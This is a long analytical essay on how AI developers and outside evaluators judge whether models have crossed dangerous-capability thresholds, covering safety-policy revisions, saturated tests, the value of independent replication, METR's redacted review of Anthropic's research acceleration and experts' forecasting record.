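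Companies have often changed the wording of their safety policies. In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for automated research in two and added a second threshold for weapons. In May, the month it activated ASL-3, it widened the group of insiders that ASL-3 security did not have to stop, which made the required safeguards easier to meet without changing the threshold.

In February 2026 Anthropic restructured its whole Responsible Scaling Policy before its models reached the higher safety levels. It said it might not be able to meet the planned requirements on its own, and that defining them to make compliance easy would have undermined their purpose. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the move away from "hard commitments" would upset some people, but pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy.

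On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a revision of its framework, only 11 days after the first statement about Astra. The changes would extend safeguards to more of the training process, and on September 1 the company still judged Astra by the old definition. Both facts make the timing look less suspicious.

Some revisions are improvements. A company may discover that a test is broken, as OpenAI did when it noticed that the name of a setting in one biology test gave away part of the answer. Outsiders can judge a revision more easily if the company applies the old and new versions to the same model and publishes both results, since they can then see whether the verdict changed only because the wording did. For Astra, OpenAI reported results on the two biology tests it was about to retire alongside results on their replacements.

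### When nothing can be ruled out

Once models saturate its tests, a developer that follows a rule-out standard has to treat every new model as having crossed the threshold, so the label no longer distinguishes between models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) already concluded that current tests were generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

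In February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in judging the risk from its models. They passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials might have resolved the uncertainty, but they took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic added that, because it was uncertain, it had only a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act.

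One answer is to decide on each precaution separately, rather than adopting all or none. Each has its own drawbacks and so requires its own level of confidence that the threshold has been crossed, as in these illustrative figures.

| Precaution | Cost if it isn't needed | Cost of omitting it if it is | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Access for vetted users only | 10 | 50 | 17% |
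| A halt to all development | 50 | 50 | 50% |

A developer whose estimate stayed at a 10% chance that the threshold had been crossed would add monitoring but not the stricter measures. If monitoring already prevented much of the harm, the stricter measures would require an even higher probability. OpenAI took a similarly graded approach in August, when it paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements.

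Another approach is to set a warning level below the threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes how developers choose a safety buffer, such as a number of months, and set their tests to give a warning that far ahead. The faster progress is, the further below the threshold the warning level has to be. If the threshold is a time horizon of 20 hours and horizons double every seven months, a warning six months ahead should come at about 11 hours. If they double every three and a half months, it should come at about 6 hours. This gives developers time to prepare, but it doesn't prevent saturation, because models will pass the easier warning tests first.

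Developers can also make their precautions reversible so that a false alarm costs less, but this works only if someone eventually obtains the evidence to reverse them. Anthropic and OpenAI both said that further evidence might lead them to relax their biological safeguards. However, Anthropic was still strengthening its ASL-3 measures in February 2026, and OpenAI still applied its High safeguards in September.

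Saturation is a more serious problem in biology than in cybersecurity. Testers can let a model attack real software on an isolated computer and see whether it succeeds, so OpenAI was able to replace "cannot rule out" with a definite finding in less than a month. Testers cannot responsibly let a novice try to make a biological weapon with a model's help. Developers have to rely on safer substitutes, and models have passed many of those. For now, developers can still test for the higher biological levels. Anthropic ruled out the next level for Opus 4, and OpenAI ruled out Critical for Astra, which scored below the cutoff on all four of OpenAI's current tests for that level. OpenAI called those cutoffs preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

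## How much is an independent replication worth?

When a developer's own tests leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, an outside check can help. How much it helps depends mainly on whether the developer and the checker could be wrong for the same reason. In an independent replication, other people repeat a finding, and their methods, data and interests differ from any that could have caused errors in the original. Few checks of AI developers fully meet that description.

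### Two positive results

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. A test is positive 80% of the time if the model has crossed and 10% of the time if it hasn't, so a positive result is eight times as likely if the model has crossed. The odds of a crossing start at 1:9. One positive result multiplies them by eight, to 8:9, which is a 47% chance. A second positive result from an independent test multiplies them by eight again, to 64:9, which is an 88% chance.

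Now suppose that half of the false positives come from a flaw that both tests share. For example, the answers to both sets of questions may have leaked into the model's training data. The table shows 1,000 such cases.

| | Crossed | Not crossed | Chance of a real crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Positive on the first test | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Also positive on an independent second test | 64 | 9 | 88% |
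| Also positive on a second test that shares the flaw | 64 | 47.4 | 57% |

In the last row, the shared flaw caused 45 of the 90 false positives, and all 45 recur in the second test. The second test's own errors also confirm about 5% of the other 45, which adds 2.4 false positives. The chance of a real crossing is therefore 64/(64 + 47.4), or 57%.

Improving the second test without fixing the shared flaw wouldn't help much. Even if it made no other mistakes, it would confirm all 80 real crossings and 45 false ones, so the chance that a confirmed crossing is real would still be only 64%.

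A failed replication would lower the chance from 47% to 16% if the second test were independent, but only to 27% if it shared the first test's flaw.

Whether these differences matter depends on the decision. In the earlier illustration, a developer should restrict access to vetted users if the chance of a crossing is above 17%, and halt all development if it is above 50%. One positive result puts the chance at 47%, so the developer should restrict access but not halt development. A positive result from a second, independent test could justify a halt, while a negative result could remove the case for restricting access.

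### What each kind of check can catch

Rerunning the same test catches lucky results and mistakes in how it was run. If a model solved 12 of 20 tasks by chance, it will probably solve fewer next time. But if it saw the answers during training, it will do just as well again, and more reruns won't reveal the problem.

Testing the same claim by another method can catch flaws in the original method. Hahn and Strassmann identified barium by chemistry, and Frisch then detected the fragments of split uranium as electrical pulses. A mistake in the chemistry could not have produced the pulses, so Frisch's result strengthened the evidence much more than repeating the crystallisation would have.

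Reviewing someone else's data catches mistakes in counting and reasoning. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR also objected that the survey was too small and that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it. But a reviewer who collects no new data will usually miss errors in the data themselves.

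### Claims that outsiders settled

| Claim | Announced | What settled it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold fusion | March 1989 | Failed repeats in many laboratories | Under six weeks for most physicists, about eight months for an official panel |
| LK-99, a room-temperature superconductor | July 2023 | Tests of the impurity and of purer samples | Just over three weeks |
| GPT-5's solutions to open Erdős problems | October 2025 | A mathematician who knew the list of problems | Days |
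| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | Computer checks of the whole proof | One day |

On March 23, 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had run a current through heavy water and measured more heat than they could explain. Other laboratories rushed to repeat the experiment, often working from news reports because the pair had given few details. Some thought they had succeeded. A team at Georgia Tech reported neutrons, a sign of fusion, but withdrew the claim within days because its detector had reacted to heat. On May 1 several groups described their failed attempts at a meeting of the American Physical Society, and most physicists stopped taking the claim seriously. In November a panel advising the US Department of Energy found the evidence unpersuasive.

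When other laboratories failed to reproduce cold fusion, its supporters replied that those laboratories had prepared their electrodes wrongly, which was hard to refute while the procedure was unclear. Outside testers of AI face a similar objection, because a tester who can't reproduce a model's result may have prompted the model badly.

On July 22, 2023, researchers in South Korea claimed that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, conducts electricity without resistance at everyday temperatures. They published the recipe with the claim, and within two weeks other people had posted videos of samples partly floating above magnets, which seemed to confirm it. But the recipe also produces copper sulphide, whose resistance falls sharply at about 104°C, close to where the Korean team had seen a sudden drop. People who followed the recipe were likely to get the same impurity,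 so their results probably shared a flaw with the original. In mid-August a group in Stuttgart reported that it had used a different method to grow pure crystals, which were insulators.

Checking the Erdős claim didn't require a laboratory. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, explained that he had marked them "open" only because he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published, and Weil deleted his post. Checking the proofs would not have revealed the mistake, which was the claim that they were new. Thirteen months later AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so anyone who had concluded from this false alarm that AI couldn't do original mathematics was soon wrong.

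Outsiders checked these claims quickly partly because so many of them cared. A routine benchmark score attracts far less scrutiny.

### A proof checked overnight

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. It contained 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Nobody could have read it in a day, but the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that it was correct the next day.

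The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they ruled out the ways such a proof can go wrong. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly the formal statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted, and not something slightly different. In case one checking program had a bug, people ran several, written by different authors in different programming languages. Two of these come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, as long as set theory is sound. The checkers worked on an exported copy that could not run code, so malicious code in the files could not interfere.

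Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that, on the day of release, one checker accepted the full proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer, and another took about 28 minutes. Slower checks were still running that evening. Two older checkers could not process the proof because they didn't support one type of definition in it, so their failure doesn't indicate a mistake in the proof.

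Andrew Sutherland, of MIT, ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Claude helped check a proof it had helped find. That would seriously weaken the check in most fields, but it hardly matters here because anyone with a powerful enough computer can download the proof and repeat the fastest check in a few minutes, and dozens of people compiled the code themselves.

Such a check is nearly decisive because false positives are rare. Suppose a checker accepts every correct proof and one false proof in 10,000. A proof with a 10% chance of being correct before the check would have a 99.9% chance after passing it. With the 80%-and-10% test above, reaching even 99% would take four independent positive results in a row.

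### Why a capability is harder to check

A proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion, so someone can check it without the model that found it, and its correctness doesn't change over time. But whether a model shows a capability again depends on the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts, and testers can reasonably make different choices about each.

The certificate for the Riemann hypothesis doesn't settle the corresponding claim about Claude's ability, because it doesn't show how much of the work Alpöge did or how often Claude fails on problems of similar difficulty. To find out, someone would have to give Claude many such problems without Alpöge's help and count how many it solves.

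Some claims about capabilities come with something others can check. A working attack on a piece of software proves that the model could produce it at least once, and anyone with a copy of the software can run the attack. Showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder, because a better prompt might still bring it out.

Claims about the pace of research are even harder to replicate, because nobody can rerun Anthropic's past year without AI. An outsider who wants to check such a claim needs the company's records, and the company decides who sees them.

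### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny describes the terms on which METR assessed whether AI had doubled the pace of research at Anthropic. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

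Brinsa adds that the access was better than METR had expected. It included internal training measurements and scores for unreleased models, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

METR's work was therefore mainly a review of Anthropic's data. METR chose its own methods and could correct faulty reasoning, and its interviews gave it some evidence beyond the scores. But if Anthropic's tests had overrated its newest models, METR would probably have overrated them too. Their agreement that the pace was close to double was stronger evidence than a rerun of Anthropic's analysis would have been, but considerably weaker than a second measurement with different tests.

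Anthropic also narrowed the project while it was under way. Bot Mutiny reports that the company had planned a check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but dropped it before METR had reached a conclusion.

### What readers could not see

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's published assessment, but METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR applied the same terms to its companion review of Anthropic's August risk report.

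METR's earlier reviews also involved secrets, but METR could usually tell readers more about them. Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examined the risk that a model's own actions could contribute to a catastrophe. It also shared an unredacted report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which discussed what the public version left out. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it left out some details and long extracts from the model's reasoning, but Lucas Sato of METR said the omissions did not affect its conclusions.

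A report can also keep evidence from the public without marking any redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that it only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the details. It was still free to criticise the report, and published its original finding that the evidence was inadequate.

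Anthropic explained the redactions in November by saying that the details could help other developers go faster. A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full version. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, Pip White, refused on December 4, saying that the information was also highly commercially sensitive (White 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

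The reason is plausible. If METR had described the techniques that produced the acceleration, rivals could have copied them, and the whole industry might have sped up. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell from a redacted page which purpose it mainly serves.

Neither purpose rules out showing the evidence to a few people in confidence. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, made this point the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026) and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Anthropic could still worry about leaks, but it had already trusted METR's staff with the same information.

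### Does it matter that METR needs permission?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if the staff involved had to meet the legal standard of independence for auditors.

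The assessment, published seven weeks later, disclosed a further conflict of interest. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic during the period, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Such a review helps with errors that are visible in the written work, but less with choices such as which questions to ask in an interview.

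Part of this criticism concerns power rather than accuracy. METR can't stop Anthropic from training a model, so it is not a regulator, but it doesn't need that power to repeat an experiment. For a replication, the ties matter only if they make METR likely to repeat Anthropic's mistakes or keep quiet about them.

Access is the more serious problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it can't do this kind of work without the company's permission. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

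Suppose an evaluator as accurate as the test above reports half of its positive findings as negative in order to keep its access. It would then report 40% of real crossings and raise a false alarm in 5% of other cases. A positive report would still be eight times as likely after a crossing as without one, so it would be as strong evidence as before, but a negative report would be much weaker evidence. If the chance of a crossing starts at 10%, a negative report from an honest evaluator lowers it to 2.4%, while one from this evaluator lowers it only to 6.6%.

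Nothing suggests that METR behaves like this, and it has repeatedly published findings that Anthropic would not have chosen. A sceptic who suspects otherwise could still give nearly full weight to METR's finding that progress had roughly doubled, and less to its agreement that the risk from the July models was low. This assumes that Anthropic preferred to hear that it had not crossed the threshold, which is uncertain.

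### What would make the check stronger

A better arrangement would give evaluators access to unreleased models, so that they could produce their own scores instead of reviewing Anthropic's data. They could also try other prompts and tools to find out how much the result depends on elicitation.

The evaluators and the company could also agree on the test beforehand. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge proved it, which is one reason nobody had to argue afterwards about what he had proved. For Anthropic's threshold, an agreement would name the twelve months to measure, the earlier period to compare them with, the models to count, and the result that would amount to a doubling. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly said that expertise and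 repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Several evaluators would be better than one, provided that they work differently. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and in October it was in early talks with Hugging Face. If all of them analysed the same internal scores, any flaw in those scores would affect all their conclusions, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed. One group could test the models on its own private tasks, while another could randomly withhold AI from some of the company's research work and compare the results. If someone other than Anthropic chose the evaluators, each would also have less reason to worry about being dropped.

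The speed of an assessment also matters, because at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, models' time horizons grew about 1.6-fold during the eleven weeks this one took. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and continuing access to internal tools, which should let them notice changes sooner. But this will also bring them closer to the people whose work they assess, and Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

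Finally, outsiders need enough evidence to judge the evaluators. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, accepts that readers must trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks readers should not also have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent, and a company gains less by hiring a friendly one. She points to METR's investigation of the breach at Hugging Face, which explained its methods but did not include the prompts or code. She thinks a careful reader of it can interpret the events about as well as she can.

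METR's assessment of Anthropic, published six weeks after Cotra's essay, fell well short of that standard. If a company has good reasons to keep evidence secret, it could show all of it to a second group of experts, perhaps at a government institute. They could confirm that METR's conclusions follow from the evidence, although they too would rely on data Anthropic had collected.

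## How accurate have experts been about AI thresholds?

When a company keeps its evidence secret, or its models pass every test, outsiders must rely mostly on expert judgement. Experts forecast when AI will reach a threshold, and they assess what today's models can already do. They have made large mistakes at both, even though the second task looks easier because the evidence already exists.

### The virology test

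The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments) when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the test. Most respondents expected this to happen after 2030. According to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

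The median expert also put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top team. AI had already matched it, so by the experts' own figures the risk was about five times their baseline estimate.

It isn't clear that experts keep to such conditional estimates once the condition is met. Some months later, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about nearly the same risk. The median answer was still 0.3%. Perhaps few of them had noticed o3's result, or perhaps they thought the test mattered less than the first group had. Experts can reasonably give a test less weight after a model passes it, but then their estimates may not change in the way they said they would.

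### What the expert panel expected

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, people in industry, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

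That is about five years early, but a reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test was small, with only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. Earlier models had solved three between them, and none had solved more than one. Two lucky solutions would have raised the score by 13 percentage points, so this miss is less certain than the one on virology.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast a stricter version of METR's time horizon, which requires a model to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%. The best model's time horizon was then 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

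The experts' forecast of a rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in just over eight months implies a doubling every seven months, which is the older rate of growth. At the newer rate, the horizon would reach nearly 8 hours by the end of the year. Their longer-range forecast was slower still. They gave even odds that a model would manage eight-hour tasks by 2030, whereas at the older rate the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to eight by September 2027. They therefore expected progress to fall below its old pace, so they were doing more than being slow to accept that it had sped up.

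### Mathematics and the research acceleration

Experts' largest errors have been about mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem like those that carry a Millennium Prize, and their median answer was about 2054. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve such a problem by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI, that solves a Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem.

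In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own forecasts and other people's. He had given a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors that probably apply to other forecasters too. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a sensible hedge at the time, but it meant he would be wrong whichever trend continued. He also failed to appreciate that low scores tend to grow by multiplication. For example, progress that doubles a score from 2% to 4% would raise a score of 10% to 20%, not 12%.

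He admits that he gave too little weight to further acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, probably underestimated it too. He forecast in 2026 that AI research would speed up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3. METR's main estimate for Anthropic in October was 1.9, although some of its modelling choices gave results as low as 1.1. The estimate also covers only one company and includes causes other than AI. The evidence that Greenblatt's forecast was too low is therefore much weaker than the evidence that AI has solved a Millennium problem.

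Some forecasters came close. At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the year-end scores. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems where 1 is the level of a human expert, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. The median forecasts were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and 7 points too high on a programming test.

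Most of these people were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. They were already inclined to expect fast progress, which helped their accuracy because progress was fast that year, but would have hurt it if progress had been slow.

### Scoring a forecast of something that happens once

A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance hasn't been refuted when it happens. Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed a way to score such forecasts in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is

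(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident mistake scores 1, and anyone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 30% can expect to score 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 by saying so. If they say 10% to sound decisive, or 50% to sound cautious, they can expect a worse score of 0.25.

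AI Digest's survey included forecasts about real capability thresholds. Respondents predicted whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels during 2025, under the framework it published in 2023.

| Risk level | Median forecast | Raised? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
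| *Average* | | | *0.26* |

The forecasters did slightly worse than if they had answered 50% every time, mostly because they underestimated how much AI could help a novice make a weapon. Epoch AI thinks models did reach that level. But OpenAI had adopted the High label in biology only as a precaution, so the question tested whether people could predict OpenAI's declaration, which is easier to score than whether a model had crossed the threshold. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI removed the category.

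Three scores are weak evidence of anyone's skill, and a longer list can mislead if its questions are related. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters on threats to humanity. It included four questions about AI, on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI did better than most participants expected on all four. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. If the four are scored as yes-or-no questions, the average Brier scores are 0.82 for superforecasters and 0.58 for experts, both far worse than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would produce. Yet anyone who underestimated AI in general would have missed all four, so this is closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Across all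 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The deadline also affects the score, so scores are comparable only when people answer the same question with the same deadline. The panel's 60% chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040 scores 0.16, while Todd's 7% chance by the end of 2027 scores 0.86, though one person could consistently have held both views.

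For a threshold that AI will cross only once, the best remedy is to ask smaller questions that can be answered soon. For example, two people might disagree about whether Anthropic's pace has doubled. One thinks its models now gain 29 points a year on the company's capability index, and the other thinks the pace is still 15 and a single jump has made it look faster. Over the next six months, the first should expect a gain of about 14 points and the second 7 or 8. If both write down the probability of a gain of more than 11 points, someone can score their forecasts when the six months are up, long before anyone settles what caused the acceleration.

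A bet can serve the same purpose. In March 2025 the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt started an online argument about exaggerated claims for AI, which led to a bet on whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that Litt has since conceded. People rarely concede an argument so clearly unless they have agreed beforehand on what would settle it.

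Accuracy on small questions doesn't necessarily carry over to large ones. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views of the long-term risks to humanity. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as those who expected it later. Forecasters can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what those scores mean, and only their predictions of the scores can be graded within a year.

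Some questions have no independent answer to check forecasts against. The expert panel, for example, forecasts whether more than half of its own members will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The result will be definite, but if members are slow to recognise a crossing, the forecasters who best predicted that delay will score highest. Such questions are also easy to misread. A passage in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* treated predictions of what panel members would later say as the probability of the event itself. The institute corrected it after readers objected.

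### Developers who felt faster

People can misjudge the present even when they are judging their own work. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and gave them 246 tasks on projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but it had actually increased their time by 19%.

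That result is now dated, since the study used models from early 2025 and developers who knew their code unusually well. The gap between the developers' beliefs and the measured effect, which METR (2026) puts at 40 percentage points on average, is of more lasting interest. After weeks of using the tools, the developers were still wrong about the direction of the effect.

METR began a second trial in late 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less. Neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect. Both were probably too low, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and those were likely the tasks where AI helped most. As AI improves, it gets harder to find people who will work without it, which makes this kind of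 trial harder to run.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed technical workers about the effect of AI on their work, keeping 349 responses after discarding ten as unreliable. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked, in three different ways, how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

Speed and value differ because people take on tasks that AI makes quick. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. The week's work would have taken 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI, so that person is 3.9 times as fast. But they might not have built the website without AI, and it may be worth little to their employer. Value is the better measure for a company that wants to know whether AI is speeding up its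 research, though it is harder to judge.

There are signs that even the value figures are too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It found only one of the seven claims broadly convincing, and it suspected that even in that case AI had increased the quantity of work more than its value. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group. They may have learned from the 2025 trial to discount their impressions, possibly by too much.

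The sample was also far from random, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have had unusual views about AI. The survey is better evidence of what respondents believe about AI than of what AI does for them.

### Novices in the laboratory

The 77 people in the study by Parry and colleagues also predicted the result of the laboratory trial with 153 novices. The trial used models that already existed, so this was mainly a judgement about the present. The median prediction was that 12% of the novices with only the internet would complete all three core tasks, and 27% of those who also had AI. The actual figures were 6.6% with only the internet and 5.2% with AI as well, and the difference was not significant.

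Virologists made the least accurate predictions, with a median of 40% for the AI group, compared with 16% for superforecasters. The study included only 17 virologists, so the size of that difference is uncertain. One explanation is that experts forget how hard their routine work is for a beginner, so a virologist may know which advice a novice needs but misjudge whether the novice can carry it out.

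### Sixteen members of staff

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. Most of its tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

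Five of the 16 people first gave other answers. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) treats the survey's answer scale as one of the more serious flaws. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher, all of them would have ticked "unlikely" (below 50%). They would have given the same answer if they had thought the chance was 1%, even though a 40% chance would justify precautions that a 1% chance would not. Nobody can score such answers afterwards either, because if the model turned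 out to be incapable, "below 50%" could correspond to a Brier score of anything from 0 to almost 0.25.

METR also doubted that the staff were calibrated, because of what it had found in its own trial. It was especially sceptical that they could estimate how much more a model they had hardly used might do with better tools. Experience with a model as it is today is of limited help in answering such questions about elicitation.

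It considered the other flaws minor:

- **Follow-up.** Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk. If some employees misread the question in one direction and some in the other, this would correct the first group and leave the second alone. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.
- **Wording.** The survey's title named the safety level at stake, and a table heading asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Both may have nudged people towards low answers.
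- **Sample.** If one in ten of the company's researchers thought that the model met the threshold, a random group of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time.

The ranking seems right, because a survey of 1,600 people would have fixed the sample but not the scale. Anthropic would have known how many of its staff put the chance between 0% and 50%, but not where in that range their estimates fell. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people write any percentage. In its report on the larger survey, it also suggested asking managers or people who study productivity, who may judge the gains more soberly than the people using the tools.

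METR still accepted, on other evidence, that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research, so the staff appear to have been right about the model. One correct result doesn't show that the survey is reliable, because a survey in which most answers mean "probably not" will look accurate every time until a model first crosses the threshold. Anthropic expected such assessments "to become substantially more ambiguous in the future".

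### Do the errors run in one direction?

AI has repeatedly passed tests sooner than experts forecast. In an older forecasting tournament with cash prizes, forecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of publications, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The experts who made forecasts in 2022 were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their low forecasts for AI.

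People tend instead to overestimate how much AI helps someone do real work. The developers thought they were faster with AI when they were slower, and the forecasters expected novices to gain far more from AI than they did.

Both errors could come from the same mistaken assumption, that the virology test and laboratory work require the same ability. A biologist who believes that only someone with real laboratory skill could do well on the test will expect AI to fail it for years, and will be surprised when a model passes. If the biologist still trusts the test after that, they will expect the model to be a great help in the laboratory, and will be surprised again when it isn't.

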